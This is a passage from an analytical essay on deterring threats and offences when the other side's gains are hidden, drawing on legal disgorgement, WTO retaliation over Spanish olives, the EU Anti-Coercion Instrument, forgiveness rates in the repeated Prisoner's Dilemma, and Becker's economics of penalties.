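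Taking away the profit may not deter someone who has other motives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a memoir about the fall of Saigon in breach of an agreement with the agency, and the US Supreme Court made him hand over his profits. But someone who writes such a book out of public duty, or for recognition, might write it even without expecting a profit. Huang also imagines an advertising firm that breaks a contract with one client to work for another with better prospects. A court can take the profit from the new job, but the firm keeps the new relationship. An extortionist who has to return the money may likewise keep a reputation that makes the next victim easier to frighten.

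Huang finds a use for this neutrality. Because disgorgement does not push the offender in either direction, a court can sometimes use it in place of harm-based damages without changing anyone's decision. If the offender expects to pay for the harm with probability *p* and to give up its gain otherwise, its expected net gain is

*p*(*g* − *h*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

This is positive when *g* is greater than *h* and negative when *g* is smaller, for any *p* above zero. In one of Huang's examples, a chemical company has to decide whether to replace a leaky rail car. It makes the same choice whether it expects to pay for the harm one time in five or every time.

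A target that can measure its losses in only some cases could therefore match its punishment to the harm in those cases and take away the offender's gain in the others. The offender must not know in advance which punishment it will face. The cases in which the target punishes according to harm must also be typical. If it does so only when its losses are unusually large, offenders will expect punishment for more than the average harm. Finally, when the target takes away the offender's gain, it must take all of it and no more.

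That last condition is the one that caused the trouble in Polinsky and Shavell's example, but mixing the two punishments makes the error much less costly. Suppose the court again reads a $1,000 gain as $950, and the offender expects to pay for the harm one time in five. Its expected net gain is then

1/5 × (1,000 − *h*) + 4/5 × 50

which is positive only if the harm is below $1,200. Under disgorgement alone, no amount of harm would have deterred it.

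A target that can measure both its own harm and the adversary's gain can charge whichever is larger. Huang notes that American copyright law gives copyright owners this choice. An infringer that cannot tell which will be larger expects to break even if its gain is larger and lose money if the harm is larger, so it has no reason to infringe. If it already knows that its gain will be larger, it expects only to break even.

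### When the offender gains more than the victim loses

Charging only for the harm does not deter an offender whose gain is larger than the harm. In a case that Huang describes, an American packing company secretly used its neighbour's egg-washing machine for three years. The neighbour, Olwell, had no plans to use the machine and had not tried to rent or sell it, so he had lost nothing, and a punishment equal to his loss would have been zero. The court let him claim the company's gain instead.

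Nebraska took river water that belonged to Kansas and gained an estimated $25 million to $61 million from it. An official appointed by the Supreme Court recommended that Nebraska pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million out of its own gain, and the Court agreed. Even with the second payment, Nebraska kept most of its gain.

By Polinsky and Shavell's standard, an act should go ahead if it does more good than harm, so they would not count every such case as a failure. In the ideal outcome for their population of a million people, just over half do the harmful act. They gain about $34 million in total, and their victims lose about $17 million. A victim has no reason to be pleased with this result unless it gets a share of the gain.

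Total welfare is a poor standard for judging threats. If Alice extorts $1,000 from Bob, her gain cancels out his loss and total welfare is unchanged, even though Bob is worse off.

Harm-based punishment can do better than gain-based punishment even if only the victims' losses count. Take the same million people and punish every harmful act, including those that do more good than harm. Suppose the punisher always estimates the harm correctly but estimates each gain slightly too high or slightly too low, equally often, and offenders can foresee each error. Gain-based punishment then fails to deter half of the people, regardless of how much harm they do, and their victims lose about $25 million. Harm-based punishment fails to deter almost as many, but they are the people whose gains exceed the harm they do. They tend to do less harm, so their victims lose only about $17 million.

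In extortion, the effect of matching the harm depends on what the threatener wants. Suppose Alice extorts $1,000 from Bob, and he later makes her lose the same amount. Her gain equaled his loss, so matching the harm is the same as disgorgement. She breaks even, and even a small error in the amount would decide whether she profits or loses.

If Bob refuses and she presses the button, he loses $10,000. Alice has $9,500 left after paying for the button, so the closest he can come to matching the harm is to arrange in advance for her to lose all of it. The break-even formula from the first section then gives

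*g*\* = (500 + 9,500) / (1,000 + 500 + 9,500) = 10/11

Even if Bob gave in nine times out of ten, Alice would still lose by threatening him. This is typical of demands for money. A target is tempted to pay only if refusing would hurt it more than paying, so the threatened harm is usually larger than the threatener's gain. A punishment that matches that harm is therefore severe.

But a demand can be worth much more to the threatener than it costs the target. If Alice wants a favour that costs Bob $1,000 and is worth $100,000 to her, the same punishment gives a break-even rate of only 1/11. Bob can observe only his own cost, not how much Alice values the favour, so he can't see the difference.

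### Countermeasures and "equivalent" retaliation

International law allows a state to respond directly to another state's breach of its obligations with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The rules appear in articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. As the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) summarizes them, a countermeasure must aim to end the breach or obtain reparation for it, and must meet conditions such as prior notice. It must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", a test that takes into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake, but not what the offender gained.

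Trade disputes provide clearer figures than the military exchanges that governments call proportional. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that wins a case against a trading partner can, as a last resort, withdraw trade benefits from it. *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality* (2007) describes this as a response "in kind", in which a second violation of the treaty offsets the first. The benefits withdrawn must be "equivalent" to the harm the illegal measure causes. According to ECDPM's *WTO Retaliation Rights for Developing Countries*, this harm has traditionally meant the trade lost because of the measure.

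According to Anderson, the losing side in a WTO dispute gets a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't, and the two sides haven't agreed on compensation within 20 days after that period ends, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. WTO members grant the request unless they all agree not to. If the losing side objects to the proposed amount of retaliation, an arbitrator decides whether it is equivalent to the damage.

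Retaliation that matches the harm done may not be large enough to make the offender change its behaviour. *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* (2013) finds that WTO rulings treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but have mostly prioritised restoring the balance between the two sides when setting the amount.

### What Spanish olives were worth

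A dispute over Spanish olives shows how an arbitrator calculates the harm. The United States had imposed extra duties on ripe olives from Spain, partly to offset subsidies to olive growers. American law required officials to presume that the full benefit of a subsidy for a raw product passed to the processed product. The EU challenged the duties in 2019, and a WTO panel ruled in 2021 that this presumption broke the rules. The United States had until January 14, 2023 to comply, and the WTO later ruled that it had not.

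The arbitrator then had to estimate how much more Spain would have exported if the United States had complied, which depended on what complying would have meant. The EU estimated its loss at $33.5 million a year. American officials replied in their *U.S. Opening Statement at the Meeting of the Arbitrator with the Parties* (USTR 2025) that the EU had used an implausible scenario, and that correcting its method reduced the figure to at most $6.15 million. They also argued in the *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (USTR 2025) that lawful duties would not have increased trade at all, which would have made the harm zero.

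*WTO: EU gains right to retaliate* (Kanth, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the arbitrator rejected the EU's scenario but also refused to assume that a lawful investigation would still have found that the whole subsidy passed through. The arbitrator instead used a pass-through rate of 0%, as if none of the subsidy for raw olives had reached the processors. This gave a loss of $13.64 million a year, which the EU can adjust for inflation. WTO members authorized retaliation up to that amount on December 19, 2025 (WTO, 2025). Spanish olive exporters had already urged the EU to use its new right, according to Corina Pons of Reuters.

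The case weakens the claim that victims can easily measure their own losses. The EU could count the olives it sold, but its loss also depended on how many it would have sold otherwise, and it had a reason to choose a high estimate. Its figure was about two and a half times the arbitrator's. A threatener that doubts the target's figures may expect to dispute them and get the punishment reduced, so the target may need an outsider to check its losses if its commitment is to be credible.

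The award also covers less than the full harm. Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-Driven After All*, explains that WTO remedies aim to change future conduct and do not make up for past injury. Nearly three years passed between the compliance deadline and the authorization to retaliate. At $13.64 million a year, the EU lost about $40 million of trade in that time and can't retaliate for any of it. An offender that can expect such a delay can profit from a violation even when the eventual yearly retaliation matches the yearly harm.

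Besides, the $13.64 million measures trade, and it is hard to tell how much losing that trade hurts the United States. An American exporter shut out of Europe may sell the same goods elsewhere and lose very little. In the equation for the threatener's net gain, *P* is the harm the punishment does to the threatener, not the target's estimate of it. A target that matches its own loss exactly knows how much harm to aim for, but still has to guess how much its response will hurt.

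Small countries are in a particularly weak position because they usually lose little trade in absolute terms, so equivalent retaliation may cost a large country far less than it gains from breaking the rules. ECDPM gives the example of Antigua and Barbuda, which struggled to make the United States obey a ruling on gambling.

The olives award removed some uncertainty by setting a method for calculating the amount of further retaliation if the United States applies the same law to other European farm products. American officials can now estimate that amount beforehand, which gives the EU something closer to the commitment that deterrence requires.

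### The EU's answer to economic coercion

While the WTO procedure deals with broken trade rules, the EU adopted the regulation mentioned above, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, to deal with threats. It covers cases in which a foreign government "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or one of its members adopt, change or drop a policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can respond with its own restrictions, such as limits on trade in services or foreign investment.

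Under Article 11(1), the response must be "proportionate and not exceed the level of injury to the Union", and the Commission must also consider how serious the coercion is, what economic effects it has and which rights of the EU and its members are at stake. Article 3 defines the injury as "a negative impact, including economic damage", on the EU, a member state or their businesses. The injury is therefore an upper limit on the response. Among responses within that limit, the Commission must prefer those that are most effective at ending the coercion and do the least damage to European businesses.

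The formula leaves out the foreign government's gain. Suppose a government would pay €1 billion to be rid of an EU policy, and blocks €100 million of imports to make the EU abandon it. If the injury is only the lost trade, the EU can respond with at most €100 million in countermeasures, a tenth of what the government hopes to gain. The regulation's wording leaves some room for a larger figure, since interference with the EU's freedom to make its own decisions is arguably an injury too, but the regulation provides no method for valuing that interference.

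The limit causes a different problem when the foreign government has only made a threat. The only loss so far, if any, is investment that nervous companies have put off. The EU could match the harm threatened, but it would have to estimate the effects of a measure that does not exist, and the threat might be a bluff. It could instead match the harm it would suffer by meeting the demand, which may be much less, or the harm done so far, which may be almost nothing.

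Article 8(11) avoids the choice by delaying the punishment. The EU can adopt its response while the threat is pending, but the response takes effect only from the date the foreign government carries out the threat. This can serve as a commitment, because the foreign government knows in advance what penalty it will face if the EU refuses its demand and it carries out the threat. But a government whose threat succeeds faces no penalty, so the measure helps only if the EU is prepared to refuse.

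The procedure is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council, made up of the member states' governments, then normally has up to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion. The Commission can usually take up to six more months to assess whether a response is justified, and the response normally takes effect within another three months. If every step takes its full time, the foreign government has about 15 months to get what it wants before the response takes effect, although the regulation allows the EU to go faster.

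The EU had apparently not used its Anti-Coercion Instrument by early November 2026, almost three years after it came into force. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote then in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real question was whether member states could agree to deploy it. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026) offers a reason why they might not. It examines 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven countries, but a qualified majority requires at least 15, so unaffected countries have to vote for a finding of coercion that could lead to retaliation against their own exporters. The Observatory recommends letting the Commission make the finding and leaving governments in control of the response.

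This political obstacle may matter more to a threatener than the size of the punishment. If the threatener sees only a one-in-ten chance that the EU will act, a response that matches €100 million of harm deters it no more than a certain loss of €10 million would.

The Commission plans to present a faster trade instrument, mainly for countering unfair competition, on December 9, 2026. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), it would let the Commission restrict access to the EU market before an investigation has finished. The EU could then respond before it knew how much harm there was to match.

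## Returning like for like, with forgiveness

A target that retaliates by inflicting losses equal to its own has to measure them first, and the dispute over Spanish olives ran for years before an arbitrator fixed the amount. Sides that deal with each other repeatedly can match moves instead. If one breaks the arrangement this month, the other breaks it next month, and neither has to measure the harm. But some breaches are accidents, and a side that answers every breach can start a feud with one that meant no harm. Forgiving a fraction of breaches ends such feuds, but forgiving too many makes breaches profitable, and the limit depends on the other side's payoffs.

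### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually study this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game behind Yudkowsky's bargaining puzzle. Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983) says that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets *R*, the reward, if both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment payoff, if both defect (earlier, *P* stood for the added punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets *T*, the temptation, and the other gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. Usually *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

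The payoffs must satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so that defecting is better in any single round whatever the other player does. They must also satisfy 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that steady cooperation is better than taking turns exploiting each other.

If the same two players meet for many rounds, each can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. Here the opponent has the threatener's role. It gains *T* − *R* by defecting for one round, so to deter this, retaliation has to lower its later payoffs by at least that much. The opponent's type is now its own set of values for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*.

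### The case for tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized. Each program played every other for a fixed number of rounds, without knowing the number, and Axelrod added up the scores (Akin, 2012, *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Tit-for-tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists as niceness (never defecting first), readiness to retaliate, forgiveness once the opponent reforms, and clarity.

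Whether a strategy wins a tournament depends on which other strategies are in it. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that consistently did well.

A better argument for tit-for-tat doesn't rely on tournament results. An opponent that defects against a cooperating tit-for-tat player gets *T*. The tit-for-tat player then defects in every round until the opponent cooperates, and in that round the opponent gets *S*. So the opponent must get *S* once before it can get *T* again, and in its other rounds it gets *R* or *P*. Since *T* and *S* add up to less than 2*R*, no pattern of play can give the opponent a long-run average above *R*. The tit-for-tat player doesn't have to know any of the four payoffs, as long as it knows that the opponent, too, would rather cooperate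 steadily than take turns defecting.

This works less well in short games, because the opponent gets its *T* first and the game may end before it has to accept the *S*. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) find in *Partners or rivals?* that when each round leads to another with probability *δ*, tit-for-tat makes every departure from cooperation unprofitable only if *δ* is greater than both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). With the usual payoffs, where *T* is 5, *δ* must exceed two-thirds, but if the opponent's *T* is 5.5, it must exceed five-sixths. In a game that continues with probability 0.8, tit-for-tat therefore deters an opponent whose *T* is 5 but not one whose *T* is 5.5, and the player cannot tell which one it faces.

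### What one mistake does

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Alice defects by accident in round 10.

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Bob | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 11 Bob copies Alice's mistaken defection while Alice copies Bob's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lead to mutual defection, where each gets 1 a round until the next mistake.

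In a long game, all four outcomes occur equally often. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the average payoff as (*R* + *S* + *T* + *P*)/4, or 2.25 with the usual payoffs. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same. Rarer mistakes don't raise this long-run average, because each feud then also lasts longer before another mistake ends it.

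### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

A generous tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability *f* by cooperating instead of retaliating. Suppose Alice and Bob both play this way and Alice defects by mistake. Bob forgives her with probability *f*. If he retaliates, Alice has the same chance of forgiving him in the next round. When *f* is one-third, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average. The philosopher Patrick Grim reports that when Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolving populations with random errors in 1992, generous tit-for-tat did best, not the plain version.

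The economist Robert Sugden proposed a different fix, contrite tit-for-tat, in which players keep track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects without cause loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing and stay in good standing. After her mistake, Alice cooperates while Bob retaliates. She does not retaliate in turn, and both cooperate again in the next round.

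Contrition preserves the deterrent because a deliberate defector still has to accept an *S* for every *T*. The player therefore doesn't have to calculate a forgiveness rate or know more about the opponent's payoffs than plain tit-for-tat requires. In simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues that started from populations of constant defectors, contrite tit-for-tat or a strategy close to it took over in 79 of 100 runs with *T* at 5.5, and in 71 of 100 with *T* at 3.5.

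Those simulations included errors in carrying out a move but no errors in perceiving the other player's move, and contrition cannot correct errors of perception. If Alice wrongly believes that Bob has defected, she retaliates and believes she is justified. Bob knows he cooperated, so he sees an unprovoked attack and feels justified in retaliating too. They end up in the same alternating feud as before.

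Pavlov, also called win-stay lose-shift, corrects both kinds of error. A Pavlov player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, so after a mistake both players defect for one round and then cooperate again. But against a constant defector, a Pavlov player cooperates every other round. The defector averages (*T* + *P*)/2, which is 3 with the usual payoffs, so it does as well as if it had cooperated. If its *T* is 5.5, it averages 3.25 and does better by defecting.

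### How much forgiveness is safe

A generous player faces the same danger but can avoid it by adjusting *f*. To find the limit, we can consider two ways of exploiting such a player in a long game.

An opponent can defect in every round. It then gets *T* whenever the player forgives and *P* otherwise, for an average of *fT* + (1 − *f*)*P*. This is no better than *R* as long as

*f* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)

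Or it can defect once, cooperate until the player is cooperating again, and then repeat the trick. Each defection gains it *T* − *R*. In the next round the player retaliates with probability 1 − *f*, which costs the opponent *R* − *S*. The trick doesn't pay as long as (1 − *f*)(*R* − *S*) is at least *T* − *R*, which means

*f* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*)

The highest safe forgiveness rate is the smaller of the two limits:

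*f*\* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

The theorems of Akin and of Hilbe and colleagues imply that if neither of these two deviations benefits the opponent, no other strategy does, however long its memory. At exactly *f*\*, the opponent does as well by cheating as by cooperating, so the player should forgive slightly less often than that, just as a target using the one-shot probability rule gives in slightly less often than its threshold.

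With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, forgiving more than one-half (2/4) of defections makes constant defection profitable. Forgiving more than one-third (1 − 2/3) makes it profitable to defect and then make amends, so one-third is the highest safe rate. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the highest safe rate drops to about 26%.

If the opponent's true *T* is 5.5, the two limits become 4/9 and 1 − 2.5/3, so raising the temptation by a tenth halves the safe rate to one-sixth. If the player still forgives one-third of defections, the opponent gains 2.5 points from a defection and loses an expected 2 to retaliation. By defecting, making amends and starting again, the opponent averages about 3.19 a round, while the forgiving player's average falls from 3 to about 2.38.

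| Opponent's *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Limit set by constant defection | Limit set by defecting and making amends | Highest safe rate | Average retaliations after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 5.5, 3, 1, 0 | 4/9 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2.5, 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 4 |

The opponent in the bottom row has the usual temptation to defect but hardly minds mutual defection, so constant defection is the deviation to worry about. A player who sees only the opponent's moves could not tell any of these types apart while cooperation lasts.

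A player who thinks all four types are possible has to forgive less than one-sixth of the time. The last column gives the average number of retaliations needed to put a mistake right, assuming that both players forgive at the same rate and make no further mistakes. Against the mildest type, this average rises from half a retaliation to five. As *T* approaches 6, the safe rate falls to zero, leaving only plain tit-for-tat, under which a mistake starts an endless feud.

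### Fixing the opponent's payoff

An equalizer strategy takes calibration further by holding the opponent's long-run average payoff at a chosen value, *π*, whatever the opponent does. Boerlijst and colleagues proved in 1997 that a player can do this while remembering only the last round.

The rule sets your probability of cooperating next by adjusting your last move, which counts as 1 if you cooperated and 0 if you defected. It subtracts *a* times the amount by which the opponent's last payoff exceeded *π*, where *a* is a positive number small enough to keep every result between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for the usual payoffs, with *π* = 2 and *a* = 1/4.

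| Last round | Opponent got | Probability of cooperating next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | *R* | 1 − *a*(*R* − *π*) | 3/4 |
| You cooperated, opponent defected | *T* | 1 − *a*(*T* − *π*) | 1/4 |
| You defected, opponent cooperated | *S* | *a*(*π* − *S*) | 1/2 |
| Both defected | *P* | *a*(*π* − *P*) | 1/4 |

Your chance of cooperating falls by 0.25 for every point the opponent gets above the target and rises by 0.25 for every point below it. Since a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the opponent's expected surplus over the entire game can't exceed four points, and its average per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. Against a constant defector, for example, you cooperate a quarter of the time, so the defector averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2 points per round. Against a constant cooperator, you cooperate two-thirds of the time, so the cooperator also averages 2/3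 × 3 = 2.

The rule uses all four of the opponent's payoffs and none of your own. With the probabilities in the table, constant cooperation earns the opponent 2 whatever its true *T* is, but constant defection earns it 2.125 if *T* is 5.5 and 1.875 if *T* is 4.5.

Sometimes a player needs to know less about the opponent's payoffs. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2016) considers the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up *c* to provide the other with a benefit *b*. In a long game, an equalizer that holds the opponent's average payoff at *π* cooperates with probability (*c* + *π*)/*b* after the opponent cooperates and *π*/*b* after the opponent defects. The player still needs two facts about the opponent, but only two: how much the opponent loses by giving and how much they value receiving.

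If the game may end, the player also has to know whether an equalizer, which can fix the opponent's payoff at a value between *P* and *R*, is possible. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) shows that equalizers become available once the chance of another round reaches the larger of (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*), which is one-half with the usual payoffs.

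In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that equalizers belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortioner, for instance, can ensure that its gain over *P* is always twice the opponent's. Both gains rise together, so the opponent does best by cooperating every time and accepting the smaller share. People are reluctant to accept it. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment in which extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game. Generous programs still earned more on average than extortionate ones, because people became more cooperative over time only when the program was generous.

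### Making an unfair opponent lose

An equalizer reduces the opponent's net gain from defecting to exactly zero, which leaves the opponent no reason either to defect or to cooperate. A court that takes away only an offender's profit has the same defect. But the player's score depends heavily on the opponent's choice. In the example above, the player averages 3.67 against a constant cooperator and 0.75 against a constant defector. McAvoy and Hauert note that no strategy of this family lets players fix their own score.

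Setting a generous target doesn't help. With *π* = 3 and *a* = 1/3, the equalizer always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with probability one-third or two-thirds, depending on its own last move. A constant defector averages 3, the same as it would get from full cooperation, while the equalizer averages 0.5.

Hilbe and colleagues describe an alternative, which they call *partner* strategies. A partner is never the first to defect, and whenever its own average payoff falls below *R*, the opponent's does too. Generous tit-for-tat qualifies if its forgiveness rate is below *f*\*. With *f* at one-quarter and the usual payoffs, a constant defector averages 2 instead of 3. The player averages only 0.75, but the opponent can now improve its own score by cooperating.

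Partner strategies also require less precise knowledge of the opponent's payoffs. An equalizer has to be tuned to their exact values, whereas a partner strategy only has to satisfy two inequalities. For example, a forgiveness rate of one-quarter works for every opponent whose *T* is below 5.25, if *R*, *P* and *S* have their usual values. Hilbe and colleagues stress that their results hold whatever the opponent's motives, since they don't assume that it is trying to maximize its score. But the player still needs bounds on *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* to know that it is using a partner strategy.

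A longer memory may reduce even that requirement. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents CAPRI, a deterministic strategy found by a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds. A CAPRI player punishes a defection from mutual cooperation once, accepts one punishment for its own lapses, and has a fixed rule for returning to cooperation. The study finds the strategy robust for any ratio of benefit to cost, though only in games without discounting. As with contrite tit-for-tat, the player decides when to forgive based on past moves, so it has no probability of forgiveness to set.

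### Slow to anger, fast to forgive

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, tested how people handle accidental defections. At Harvard, 384 subjects played a repeated donation game for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the other player's actual move, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. At the highest ratio, control groups played with an error rate of 1/16 or with no errors.

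By the logic of the forgiveness formula, a player who defects saves the cost of cooperating but may lose the benefit of the other player's cooperation in the next round. There is another round with probability 7/8, and because chance reverses some moves, deciding to retaliate lowers the probability of actual cooperation by only 3/4. Certain retaliation therefore takes away, on average, 7/8 × 3/4, or about 0.66, of the benefit. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, this loss is 0.98 of the cost, so even a tit-for-tat player who never forgives falls just short of deterring defection. At the higher ratios, a player can forgive some defections and still deter them.

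| Benefit ÷ cost | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe rate for generous tit-for-tat | none | 24% | 39% | 62% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Cooperation right after the partner's first defection | under a third | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after having retaliated | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |
| Estimated share playing tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
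| Estimated share always defecting | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% |

The experimental figures come from the last four games of each session. At a ratio of 2, subjects let a first defection pass 63% of the time, far more often than generous tit-for-tat could safely allow. They could do this safely because most of them kept track of repeated defections. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted 20 candidate strategies to the data and found that the common cooperative ones retaliated only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. Some players then punished once or twice and tried cooperating again, while others never cooperated again. About two-thirds of the subjects seem to have looked back more than one round, compared with roughly a quarter in games without errors.

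The errors seem to have made people more patient. At the highest ratio, subjects overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was 1/16 and 66% when it was 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. How much money they gave a stranger in a separate task did not predict how lenient they were, which suggests that they were being strategic rather than kind.

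Leniency was slightly more profitable than immediate retaliation. At a ratio of 4, retaliating only after two defections in a row earned an expected 29.67 points a game against the mix of strategies that subjects used, compared with 29.01 for tit-for-tat. However, an opponent can exploit this leniency by alternating between defecting and cooperating, since it then never defects twice in a row. The most profitable strategy at that ratio would have been to defect in the first round and then retaliate only after two defections in a row. It would have earned 0.2% more, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it.

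Constant defection earned only 21.04 at the same ratio, yet nearly a quarter of the subjects appear to have chosen it. Many of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn what it would earn. A target can therefore make offending unprofitable and still face offenders who haven't noticed that it is.

FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* experiment, which succeeded. The finding that people do well to overlook a first offence when accidents are common therefore has reasonable support, at least among students playing for small sums. It is weaker evidence about hidden payoffs, because although the experiment hid the partner's intentions, every subject had the full table of payoffs, which was the same for both players. Every defection was also the same size, whereas outside the laboratory people often misjudge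 how hard they are retaliating. Subjects returned to cooperation about twice as often when the benefit was 2.5 or 4 times the cost as when it was 1.5 times. A player that doesn't know what the other side gains from cooperating cannot adjust in this way. It can retaliate every time and accept the resulting feuds, or it can forgive at a rate low enough to deter the greediest opponent it thinks likely.

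## Threatening more than any likely gain

A player who can't see the other side's payoffs can forgive rarely enough to deter the greediest opponent it thinks likely. A target that chooses the size of its punishment can make it large enough to deter that opponent, then add a large margin. Suppose again that threateners gain anything from 0 to 100. A guaranteed punishment of 300 deters all of them, and would still do so if the target had misjudged the range and the greediest threatener gained 250.

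As Schelling noted, a larger threat does the target no more harm than a smaller one if it works. Craswell makes the same point about the law in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999). Suppose a firm breaks the law only if it runs more than a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste, and courts never make mistakes. The penalty could then be infinite without making any firm too cautious, since every firm can avoid it by keeping the risk at 1%.

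### High penalties and few police

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) that large penalties also save money. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A state that cared only about deterrence could reduce offences "almost at will" by convicting nearly every offender and setting punishments above the gain. But police and courts are expensive, and a state can get the same deterrence with fewer of them by raising penalties.

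An offender who cares only about the average outcome weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, equivalent to a certain fine of $100. The table shows other ways to reach the same figure. It assumes each conviction costs $2,000, roughly what Becker says the United States spent per arrest for major felonies in 1965.

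| Chance of conviction | Fine | Expected fine | Cost of convictions per 1,000 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200 | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $100 | $20,000 |

Becker writes the total loss to society as

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* the net damage they do, *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the penalty. The last term is the social cost of the punishments themselves. For fines, *b* is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison it is more than 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also have to pay the guards.

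If the state halves *p* and doubles *f*, *pf* stays the same. People who care only about the average punishment commit as many offences as before, so the first and last terms don't change, but *C* falls. The state can repeat this until *p* is close to zero and *f* is enormous. The case is stronger for people who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin frightens them more than a larger chance of a milder punishment with the same average.

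But some offenders like risk. They would rather face a 1% chance of losing $10,000 than a 10% chance of losing $1,000, so moving down the table deters them less. Becker cites early estimates from American state data in which the number of felonies usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk, and the best policy keeps both *p* and *f* at moderate values.

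Becker's other reservation is that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser offences, but the authorities rarely carried it out.

### Prices and sanctions

A large penalty also makes small errors in its size unimportant. The legal scholar Robert Cooter developed this idea in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* (1985) summarized. A price is what someone pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The total price rises gradually as someone does more, whereas a sanction imposes a sudden loss as soon as they break the rule.

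This jump is usually more than enough to deter people, so few of them are close to indifferent. Moderate changes in the size of a sanction, or in how often officials impose it, therefore have little effect, but moving the line has a large effect. With a price, many people are close to indifferent, so a small change in it alters what they do.

Among the threateners with gains from 0 to 100, if the target sets a punishment of 50 and it hurts a fifth less than intended, the share of types that profit rises from 50% to 60%. If a punishment of 300 falls short by the same fraction, the threatener still loses 240 and no type profits. Even if the target also failed to punish half the time, the expected punishment would be 120, which is still more than the largest gain.

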